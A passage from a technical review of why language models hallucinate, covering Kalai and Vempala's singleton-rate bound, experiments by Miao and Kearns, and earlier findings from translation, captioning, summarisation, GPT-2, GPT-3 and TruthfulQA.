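For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Abstentions do not count as occurrences. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. Both papers use a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays as an illustration, not a measurement. With 364 wrong dates, the second term takes off 0.5 percentage points. The third term, an allowance for chance, depends heavily on N.

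| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the inequality is too loose to establish a minimum error rate, though a model trained on so few may still invent many birthdays. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model must get at least 18% of its replies wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong.

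These figures are much lower than the 90% in the earlier example because they average over all questions, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text, and most of that text is about famous people. If 22% of the questions concern people whose birthday the model has never seen, and it invents a date for 90% of them, about 20% of all its replies are false. A user who mostly asks about obscure people will see a far higher rate. To predict how many falsehoods users would meet, even a researcher who knew the exact singleton rate would also have needed to know what they would ask.

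### Are base models calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that large base models are calibrated in practice. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A figure in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that, before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was clearly worse afterwards.

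Both results fit the theory, but neither tests the premise directly. Kalai and Vempala note under the GPT-4 figure that a multiple-choice test does not measure calibration in free writing. Choosing among four letters is a different task from spreading probability over millions of possible statements. The preprint suggests checking δ more directly by comparing how many real texts and how many of the model's own texts exceed the threshold, but the GPT-4 figure contains no such comparison. The argument from the loss is probably still the best reason to expect a small δ in a base model.

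The bound doesn't support reading the second half of the GPT-4 figure as proof that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination by making a model less calibrated. A large δ makes a low error rate possible but doesn't produce one. For example, a model that answered "1 January" whenever it was asked for a stranger's birthday would be badly miscalibrated and still wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models, with some success, to predict whether they could answer a question. A model can therefore hold usable information about the limits of its knowledge. This is consistent with the birthday example, because the cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching what writers do, and a model can do that without using that information to decide when to abstain.

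*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the most direct test of the link between rare facts and hallucination. Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records were repeated, they varied the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

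That supports the predicted direction but not the exact formula. If every fact occurs only once, a perfectly calibrated model should hallucinate almost all the time. Miao and Kearns found that the bigram models did so only half the time and became less calibrated as the share of such facts rose. They treat the bound as a guide rather than checking it strictly, because the coefficients varied considerably between models and data sets. Bigram models are also limited because they choose the year from the genre alone, so they can easily attach the year of one comedy to another.

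Miao and Kearns then created miscalibration on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the data halved hallucination. They also fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions was no lower than just before the change. In two versions of GPT-2, however, extra weight late in training increased hallucination, while extra weight at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. The kind of miscalibration evidently matters as well as the amount.

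The experiments are valuable because they vary the rarity of facts directly, which is hard to do with a commercial model. But the models are small, the biographies are artificial, and the paper's two named reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem it investigates.

### Objections to the model

Real training text is full of errors, repetition and outdated claims, and its documents are not independent. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bounds are lower bounds, so these complications should only increase hallucination. This is convincing for false statements in the data, since a model that hallucinates after training only on true statements is unlikely to improve by training on false ones. It is less convincing for the assumption that unseen facts have no pattern. Real facts overlap and provide evidence about one another, and a model that can use this evidence will guess better than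 the theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala concede that some features of the real world, such as documents that contain several facts, might reduce hallucination below their bound. Their caution seems better founded than Das and Srivastava's greater confidence that realistic settings would leave the conclusions intact or strengthen them.

A stronger objection is that software need not choose answers at random. In the birthday example, each possible date for a stranger has a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.25%, while "I don't know" has 10%, which makes it the most probable complete answer. In this example, a system that always gave the most probable answer would never invent a birthday, and it would still give the dates it had learned, since each of those has a probability of 90%. The theorem allows this because such a system would be far from calibrated.

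In practice, choosing the most probable answer avoids an invented date only under narrow conditions. Chatbots usually choose one token at a time rather than comparing complete answers. If most writers begin with "She was born on", the most probable opening commits the model to giving a date before it has to choose among the 365 possibilities. Even if the model did compare complete answers, the most probable one would still be an invented date if writers admitted ignorance less than once in 366 replies. People rarely write online that they do not know a stranger's birthday, and when they do, they phrase it in many ways, which divides the probability among different answers.

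Kalai and Vempala claim, and OpenAI's preprint repeats, that the statistical argument does not depend on predicting one word at a time. Because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its words, its loss is the sum of their losses, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. The preprint adds that people also speak one word at a time. On this view, language models hallucinate because they are fitted to the distribution of text, and a system that produced whole pages at once would have the same problem.

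This is correct as a statement about the training objective, so "next-token prediction" is an imprecise name for the cause. But both papers leave computation out of their analysis. A system that writes word by word can start an answer that it cannot finish truthfully, as the birthday example with a fixed opening shows. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may happen in transformers because of their computational limits.

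### Why this does not make hallucination inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. Such a system would be a terrible model of human text and a very limited assistant, but it shows that a machine that can abstain can avoid errors.

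In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli reached a stronger conclusion with a different argument. They treat a language model as a computable function and define hallucination as any disagreement with a function that gives the correct output for every input. Using a diagonal argument, they take a list of all the models in some class and construct a correct function that differs from the first model on one input, from the second on another, and so on, so that no model on the list matches it on every input.

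The argument is valid, but it covers more than confident falsehood. The function defined as correct can be constructed specifically to defeat the models on the list, and the proof doesn't show how often they would fail on questions that people ask. Under the proof's definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination unless it is the required output. If hallucination instead means stating a falsehood as known, a model that abstains on those inputs has failed to answer but has not hallucinated.

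The computer scientist Yann LeCun made another argument in talks in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that models of this type cannot be made reliable.

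This conclusion assumes that the risk of error is about the same at every token and that mistakes can't be corrected later, neither of which is generally true. Models seldom err about country capitals or Einstein's birthday, and their errors cluster around facts that are rare in the training data. Longer output can also be more accurate. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials when it had to answer immediately, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling out the word first. In LeCun's formula, the problem also comes from the length of an answer, whereas Kalai and Vempala's theorem would apply even to a one-word answer.

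A more limited kind of inevitability has good support. OpenAI's preprint cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, on the trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data cannot do both. A developer can still choose a model that avoids invalid output by stating less.

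### Could anyone have derived this earlier?

Kalai and Vempala posted their paper in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, when hallucination was already well known in the field. Most of the ideas they used were much older, and a theorist in 2005 could have understood the whole proof. Maximum likelihood and cross-entropy had been in textbooks for decades. Good published the missing-mass estimate in 1953, Dawid wrote about calibrated forecasters in 1982, and David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved in 2000 how quickly Good's estimate becomes accurate. The learning theory behind the later reduction dates mainly from 1971 to 1994.

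That does not mean the same theorist would have found it. Kalai and Vempala had to apply calibration to pieces of information instead of words, and to choose a condition on unseen facts that made the argument work, and they already knew the result they wanted. The proof is still valid, but the theory is supported mainly by implications they did not build into it. One such implication held when Miao and Kearns made facts rarer and hallucination increased. Invented references count against the theory, because most publications appear several times in the training data and the bound gives no reason to expect many errors about them.

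Unlike the theorem, the birthday example requires only minimising a function of one variable and noticing that writers and models are ignorant of different things. Researchers could have done this calculation at any time since they began to train language models by maximum likelihood. In 2018, however, it would have been hard to judge whether it described real systems, because the evidence that large language models are calibrated came mainly between 2020 and 2023. For a trigram model of the 1990s, the calculation would have been correct but of little interest, because such a model could rarely complete a plausible sentence.

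At least one of the authors was already thinking about a related problem in 2018, when Steve Hanneke, Adam Kalai and two colleagues published *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. The paper analysed a way of training a model by asking a judge, such as a person, whether its outputs are valid. They evidently expected that fitting a model to examples would not stop it from producing invalid output. Their paper states the general problem but does not predict that a chatbot would confidently assert falsehoods.

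Researchers could therefore have derived this kind of failure before it became notorious, from premises that were plausible in 2018 but not yet well tested. Its scale could not be derived in the same way, because the bound depends on the singleton rate for each type of fact and the mix of questions that users will ask. The theorem also cannot be used to determine how long the failure would persist, since it constrains a model only while the model is close to calibrated, and post-training can make it less calibrated.

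## What text-generation research reported from 2015 to 2021

Years before ChatGPT, researchers trained neural networks to translate sentences, describe photographs, summarise news articles and write up basketball games, and often found invented content in the output. Most of these systems had two parts. An encoder turned the input, such as a German sentence or a table of scores, into numbers. A decoder, in effect a small language model that also used those numbers, then wrote the output. Developers usually trained both parts by maximum likelihood on human-written outputs.

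In 2015 the surprise was that neural text generation worked at all. Andrej Karpathy began his blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) by recalling the first network he trained to caption images. Such networks were commonly thought to be hard to train, but within a few dozen minutes his was writing descriptions "on the edge of making sense". Someone who had just watched this happen would probably have attributed a wrong detail to the technology being new.

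### Fluent but wrong

Fluency soon stopped being the main difficulty. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained networks to write reports of professional basketball games from tables of statistics. Their data covered about 4,900 games, each with about 628 table entries and a report by a professional writer. They also built a separate program that extracted claims from the networks' reports, such as a team's score, and checked them against the tables.

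A program extracted claims from the test reports and checked them against the table. About 72% of the claims in the best network's reports matched, compared with 92% in the human reports and 99% in the reports of a crude program that put names and numbers into fixed sentences. The checking program made mistakes of its own, but human raters also found more errors in the networks' sentences. They counted 1.48 contradictions of the table per sentence for one version of the best network and 0.70 for the professional writers.

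One generated report stated that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets". It also described a victory "in front of their home crowd", which nothing in the table supported. Wiseman and colleagues called this phrase a hallucination and commented that it was "presumably likely according to the language model". Their comment is close to the later explanation that attributes hallucination to maximum-likelihood training, although they mostly blamed the networks' weak methods for selecting and copying entries from the table.

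The usual automatic score was BLEU, originally a translation metric, which measures how many short runs of words an output shares with a human reference. The best network scored 14.5 and the fixed sentences 6.8, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the network, even though it was less accurate.

Neural translation systems could also produce fluent text unrelated to the source. For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German–English systems on five kinds of text and tested each system on all five. Given a film subtitle meaning "Look around you", the system trained on software texts wrote "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls". The system trained on medical documents produced what looks like the reference number and title of an official work programme for 2002. An older statistical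 system trained on the same medical documents wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is also useless, but readers can easily see that the translation failed. Koehn and Knowles warned that hallucinated content would mislead people who used neural translation to get the gist of a text.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical systems mostly conveyed the meaning in poor English, while neural systems mostly wrote good English with the wrong meaning. Google researchers reported in 2018 that even a simple search easily turned up strange translations. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, described such translations as "completely untethered from the source material" and developed a method for provoking them.

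Image captions let researchers study the cause more closely, because they can list what is in a picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, checked captions for 80 common kinds of object. Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture. One system described a woman on the phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, while another system's correct caption scored 0.54.

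Rohrbach and colleagues suspected two causes of hallucination, misreading the image and relying too much on which words usually go together. To separate them, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a picture of a meal, a captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The word model's first choice was "fork", which was not among the image model's top guesses. Across several versions of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word model's predictions. Early in training, one version's errors were closer to the word model's predictions, and they later moved towards the image model's, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

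Training captioning systems directly on a quality score often made them hallucinate more. Some developers used reinforcement learning after ordinary training to increase a system's CIDEr score. In one system this raised the score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions that mentioned an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues made this comparison for five systems, and the share rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in one. They suggested that CIDEr did not penalise invented objects enough.

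### A practitioner's complaint

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who had long worked on software that turns data into text, returned from a conference in November 2018 worried that neural systems were making up content. In *hallucination in neural nlg* (Reiter, 2018), he gave an example from a competition to describe restaurants. The input listed a coffee shop called Cotto, near The Bakers, but one neural system added that its prices were low and another called it a pub. Reiter considered such errors completely unacceptable in medical, financial or engineering texts, and probably in consumer products too. He noted that systems built from hand-written rules had much less of this problem.

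He blamed evaluation methods for letting researchers overlook it. If the reference were "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", he expected the false "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" to get a higher BLEU score than a correct two-sentence description, because the false version shares longer runs of words with the reference. In a later post, *Challenging NLG datasets and tasks*, he wrote that he had been "shocked" that many researchers did not seem to care about factual mistakes.

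Translation puzzled Reiter because BLEU predicted human ratings of translations fairly well. He concluded that either neural translators did not hallucinate or their users did not mind, and he found both surprising. A reader replied that Google's translator often changed prices in Danish kroner to another currency. Reiter then accepted that such errors might be too rare to affect an average score but very bad when they occurred. By then, Koehn and Knowles had published their examples. Reiter was a specialist who was actively worried about hallucination, so his uncertainty about translation shows how scattered the evidence was.

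### Summaries that add to their source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* divided hallucinations into two kinds, a distinction the field has kept. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), all at Google, studied systems that summarise a BBC article in one sentence. They counted any content that the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true.

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the source. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A system called Khan a "former London mayor", combining words from the article into a claim the article did not make. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in the source. Another system changed Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", although the article did not mention a Nigel. Extrinsic additions can be true, as when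 a third system correctly dated the election to 2016, a year the article did not mention.

Three trained annotators read four systems' summaries of 500 articles, along with the sentences BBC journalists had written. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one of the same words. Annotators then checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search.

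| Writer | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful or factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 25.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

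The journalists "hallucinated" about as often as the networks because their sentences were introductions to the articles rather than true summaries, and often included facts that the rest of the article left out. Those facts were presumably correct, but more than 90% of the details the networks added were wrong. The networks had learned to add details but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

Maynez and colleagues attributed hallucination partly to maximum-likelihood training, which does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful to the source, and partly to the journalists' summaries, from which the networks learned to add things. They also blamed the models themselves, since the networks misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Pretraining helped but was "still far from solving the problem", and they considered hallucination perhaps the most critical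 challenge in this kind of summarising.

They also tested a fifth system, built on one of OpenAI's early GPT models, the closest in design to today's chatbots. It turned Goldsmith into a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" who was seeking to become Labour's candidate. This system did so badly on automatic scores that they left it out of the human evaluation, so the study's most detailed results don't cover this type of model.

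### Noisy references and the likelihood objective

The most common explanation was that the human-written examples contained facts a system could not have found in its input. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020), which reexamined Wiseman and colleagues' basketball data, called such content in the human reports a "major culprit". Wiseman and colleagues had met the same problem with a second collection of reports, written by fans. Many of these covered things that were not in the tables, and all of the networks did so poorly on them that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

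Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from a large news collection and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text a system would receive. One passage reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and its headline added that businesses could get it on Thursday. A model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability there will also tend to invent days for other events.

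They argued that the loss function made this noise a serious problem. The loss has no upper limit, so a model has to assign some probability even to examples it cannot predict from the input. The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

Kang and Hashimoto proposed judging a model by how easily an ideal judge could tell its output from human writing, rather than by its likelihood loss. A model that reproduced 95% of human headlines perfectly but gave the other 5% zero probability would have an infinite likelihood loss, but would score only 0.05 on this measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the measure is hard to optimise directly, they approximated it with a method called loss truncation. They first trained a model normally, then continued training while ignoring the examples with the highest loss, which made up 60% of the examples in their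 main experiment.

For each headline, the researchers generated many candidates and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. Human raters scored the headlines on how much of their content was in the article, and gave these an average of 3.79. Headlines sampled from an ordinary model scored 2.96, and those from beam search, which looks for a highly probable output, scored 3.51. Human-written headlines scored only 3.63 because many of them contained outside facts. The results support the diagnosis, but the change in training and the selection of probable candidates both contributed, and the ratings do not separate their effects. The selected headlines were also far less varied than those from ordinary sampling.

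This diagnosis differs from the later argument about maximum likelihood, in which a model invents facts even if all its training text is true. But "noise" in these studies meant details that the network could not derive from its input, and those details could be true. Microsoft's software may well have become available on Thursday, and the BBC journalists probably got their facts right.

### Exposure bias

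Some translation researchers suspected exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training, a translation model predicts each word from the correct preceding words of a human translation, but in use it predicts from its own previous words, which may be wrong. A model trained only to continue correct text may rely too heavily on those words, so that one mistake leads to more. Koehn and Knowles had already suggested in 2017 that a solution might lie in training that went beyond predicting single words after perfect text.

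In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical texts and used it to translate law, software texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Human evaluators judged 33–35% of these translations to be hallucinations, meaning at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% for medical texts. The system translated a verse warning the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets.

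Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further with Minimum Risk Training, which uses the model's own output. The model generates several translations, a program scores them against a human translation, and training shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones. The hallucination rate on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another.

They also measured the probability the original model gave to a correct translation and to a random sentence of the same length from the medical texts. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so once the model had started on the wrong sentence, little would bring it back to the correct one.

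Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias was "partially to blame", which is fair because most of the hallucinations remained. Their results are also evidence against random word choice as the main cause of hallucinations. The original models' hallucination rate rose from 27–28% to 37–39% when the software searched more thoroughly for a probable output, by considering 50 candidate translations at each step instead of one.

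### Memorised examples

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) connected hallucination with rare training examples. They drew on Vitaly Feldman's theory that a model may have to memorise unusual examples to do well, because it has few similar ones to learn from.

To find the memorised examples, they trained ten translation models on different random parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. They counted a sentence as memorised if models that had seen it in training translated it much better than models that had not. When they put a common word in front of each German sentence, the translation changed completely for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but for only 1 of 100 others chosen at random. The gap was much smaller with the strictest measure of memorisation, which counted only exact matches with the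 human translation: 8 memorised sentences against 4 random ones.

This explains why a model might be fragile where it seems to have learned something, but not why it would invent a birthday, where it has learned too little. Raunak and colleagues therefore treated hallucinations that appear without a change to the input as a separate problem, and suspected that mismatched sentence pairs in the training data caused them. They added 21,000 such pairs, about 12% of the resulting data, in four patterns. In their published samples, the model trained without added noise correctly translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation, while a model trained with a few wrong pairs repeated many times translated it as "that is what she said".

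They also noted that the Google researchers had suspected in 2018 that instability in the decoder caused hallucination, but that attempts to fix hallucination by addressing this instability had been inconclusive. By 2021, researchers had at least four plausible causes, each with some experimental support, but did not agree on their relative importance.

### From translators to chatbots

Hallucination appeared in translation, captioning, summarising and reports generated from data, and in recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. This range of tasks and designs made it more reasonable to expect the same failure in chatbots. Researchers had also noticed that the false output was fluent and that standard scores did not reliably detect it. They had published one of the main causes, maximum-likelihood training, which Maynez and colleagues and Kang and Hashimoto both criticised in 2020.

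A summariser can take most of its facts from the article, but a general language model that answers a question without a source has to take every fact from what it learned in training. Anyone who thought about the journalists' extra facts could therefore have inferred that if summarisers filled in missing details with plausible ones, a model with no article should do so far more often, except where it had learned the answer. This inference seems a stronger warning than any single hallucination rate, because it concerns what happens when a model has less information than the people whose writing it imitates.

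But researchers at the time had reasons not to take that step. These systems worked from a source, and hallucination usually meant departing from it. Maynez and colleagues contrasted summarising with open-ended writing, which, they wrote, "requires the model to hallucinate text". A program that continued stories was supposed to invent things. Researchers who studied such programs worried more about dull and repetitive output, and many of their criticisms of maximum likelihood concerned that problem. The distinction between the two tasks was reasonable while people used language models mainly to continue text, but it was no longer safe to rely on once they started asking those models for facts.

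The emphasis on data also made the problem look fixable. If models hallucinated because the training headlines mentioned days missing from the articles, developers could filter out those headlines. This only works when each example has an input to check it against. Pretraining text has no such input, so developers have no equivalent way to remove facts that the model could not have known.

The strongest reason for optimism was that these systems were small. Raunak and colleagues' translation model had 42 million parameters, less than 3% as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. Koehn and Knowles had shown that more training data could greatly improve translation. With 0.4 million words of training text, their English–Spanish system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body. With about 12 million words, it translated the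 headline correctly. In Maynez and colleagues' study, pretraining increased the share of faithful or factually correct summaries from at most 27% to 35%. These trends made it sensible to expect fewer hallucinations from much larger models.

There were already signs that scale alone might not prevent hallucination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes an attempt to replace invented names and numbers in summaries with the right ones from the article. Sometimes the article contained no suitable replacement, most often when a pretrained model had written the summary. The researchers suspected that these models were drawing on associations from pretraining. If so, more pretraining could supply both true background knowledge and more material for plausible additions. In 2021 Reiter wrote in *Why neural language models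 don't work well in NLG* that hallucinations in texts generated from data happened "on a grand scale". He was writing on the blog of Arria, which sold competing technology, but the published error rates gave his claim some support.

Those rates were little help in predicting how often a chatbot would be wrong. They ranged from 1–2% for translations of familiar medical texts to 79% for one summariser, partly because the tasks differed and partly because the summarising study counted added information as hallucination even when it was true. None of the studies measured how often a model without a source would invent an answer to a factual question.

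The warnings were also less prominent at the time than they look now. Koehn and Knowles listed six challenges for neural translation and mentioned hallucinated content only briefly, under one of them. Wiseman and colleagues were at least as concerned with which facts a report selected and in what order. By 2020 hallucination had become a main subject in summarisation, in work by Maynez and colleagues. In a 2022 survey, Ziwei Ji and colleagues treated hallucination in translation, captioning, summarisation and other tasks as a single problem. They also noted that the term had entered computer vision in 2000 with a more positive meaning, for techniques that add plausible detail to images. A researcher could have connected the earlier findings by 2020, but only by reading across several fields that mostly studied the problem separately.

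## What was said in advance about large language models

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, continued whatever text a user gave it, whereas the earlier translators and summarisers had a source to work from. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported repetition, abrupt changes of topic and "world modeling failures", such as describing fires under water. It also found that GPT-2 did best on subjects that were common in its training data. About half of its samples on Brexit or Miley Cyrus were reasonable, but it could do poorly on technical or esoteric subjects. The later theory of hallucination also depends on how often something appears in the training data, but OpenAI was judging how well the samples read, not whether they were true.

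Invention was a strength in fiction. The best-known GPT-2 sample continued a mock news report about unicorns in the Andes and introduced their discoverer as Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist at the University of La Paz. The prompt did not mention him, but readers had no reason to object because the story was fictional.

OpenAI was more worried about malicious use, and held back the full model for nine months in case people used it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reviewed those months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, concentrating on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. They listed medical question answering among GPT-2's beneficial uses and added a footnote about the importance of understanding a model's biases in medicine, but the footnote did not mention false answers. They expected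 further research to bring "higher output quality and accuracy".

The clearest warning was in the model card that OpenAI published with the full GPT-2 model in 2019. A model card is a short statement of a model's intended uses and limits. According to the card, quoted on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, large language models "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so OpenAI did not support uses that required the text to be true. Many people would use ChatGPT in this way three years later. In its notes to the code, OpenAI added that the training texts contained factual inaccuracies, so the models were likely to be inaccurate too, often in ways that a quick reader would miss. Inaccurate training texts explain repeated errors but not invented ones, whereas the model card's warning was broad enough to cover both.

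### Language models as stores of knowledge

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace a database. They gave BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". On their largest set of facts, BERT's first choice was right about a third of the time, although it could not look anything up. They found its performance competitive with some systems that extracted facts from text. BERT had to fill every blank, so the test counted an invented birthplace as an ordinary wrong answer.

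Almost three years before ChatGPT, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer described hallucination and much of its cause in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020). They fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer questions from memory. Larger models did better, and the largest could compete with systems that searched for the answer. But near the end of the paper, they warned that their model hallucinated realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. They added that maximum-likelihood training gave no guarantee that a model would learn any particular fact.

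Few people would have remembered the paper for that warning. Its main result was that knowledge increased with model size, which suited the optimism of the time. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying of GPT-2 in October 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things". He was right, but a model that did amazing things could also produce invented facts.

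### GPT-3 and the convincing article

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers gave models of different sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories and had them write matching articles. About 80 people per model then judged whether articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model but only 52% of the time about GPT-3, barely better than guessing. The researchers considered people's ability to tell the difference a potentially important measure of quality, because developers train such models to match human writing.

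"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), which introduced GPT-3, noted that factual inaccuracies could show that a model had written an article, since the model had no access to the facts behind the article's title. This is a good explanation of fabrication, but the paper offered it as a clue for detecting machine-written text.

OpenAI printed the GPT-3 article that people found hardest to identify as machine-written, to show how convincing the model could be. Only 12% of judgements about it were correct. The article was about a split in the United Methodist Church. GPT-3 wrote that the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodist Church that year to create the United Methodist Church.

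The paper's main discussion of limitations covered repetition, incoherence, self-contradiction and difficulty with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. The researchers also suspected that scaling up pure prediction would reach a limit, and suggested learning an objective from people or adding reinforcement learning. They named question answering as a beneficial application, and their discussion of harms concentrated on misuse and bias.

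Users soon found the problem themselves. In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 who was president of the United States in 1600, and it answered "Queen Elizabeth I". He observed that GPT-3 did not reply that a question made no sense or that it did not know the answer.

### Text without reference to meaning

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how words combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers supply the meaning and so mistake fluent text for an informed statement. Most of the paper concerned other dangers, including the environmental cost of training and the biases in huge, poorly documented collections of text.

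Their account explains why fluency is not evidence of truth. It is less helpful for predicting which statements will be false, because it applies equally to the capital of France, which models usually get right, and to a stranger's birthday, which they usually get wrong.

People who worked on search knew about the problem. In May 2021, Donald Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the search index with a language model, but acknowledged that existing models tended to hallucinate and could not point to supporting documents. Chirag Shah and Bender argued against such proposals in March 2022. After ChatGPT's release, VentureBeat reported the renewed objection that language models were "not fit" for search, partly because their design leads them to make things up.

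### TruthfulQA and the imitative falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, September 2021) was the most thorough early measurement of false answers. It distinguished two reasons why a language model might answer falsely. The model might not have learned the training distribution well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Or the false answer might be common in human writing, so that training encouraged it. The paper called this second kind an imitative falsehood. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

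They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried an initial set on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was always true. They scored informativeness separately. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the false answers.

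A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, at a suggested pace of two minutes each. Of these answers, 94% were true, and 87% were both true and informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of questions. GPT-3's results at four sizes with the ordinary prompt, and at the largest size with the helpful prompt, were as follows:

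| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
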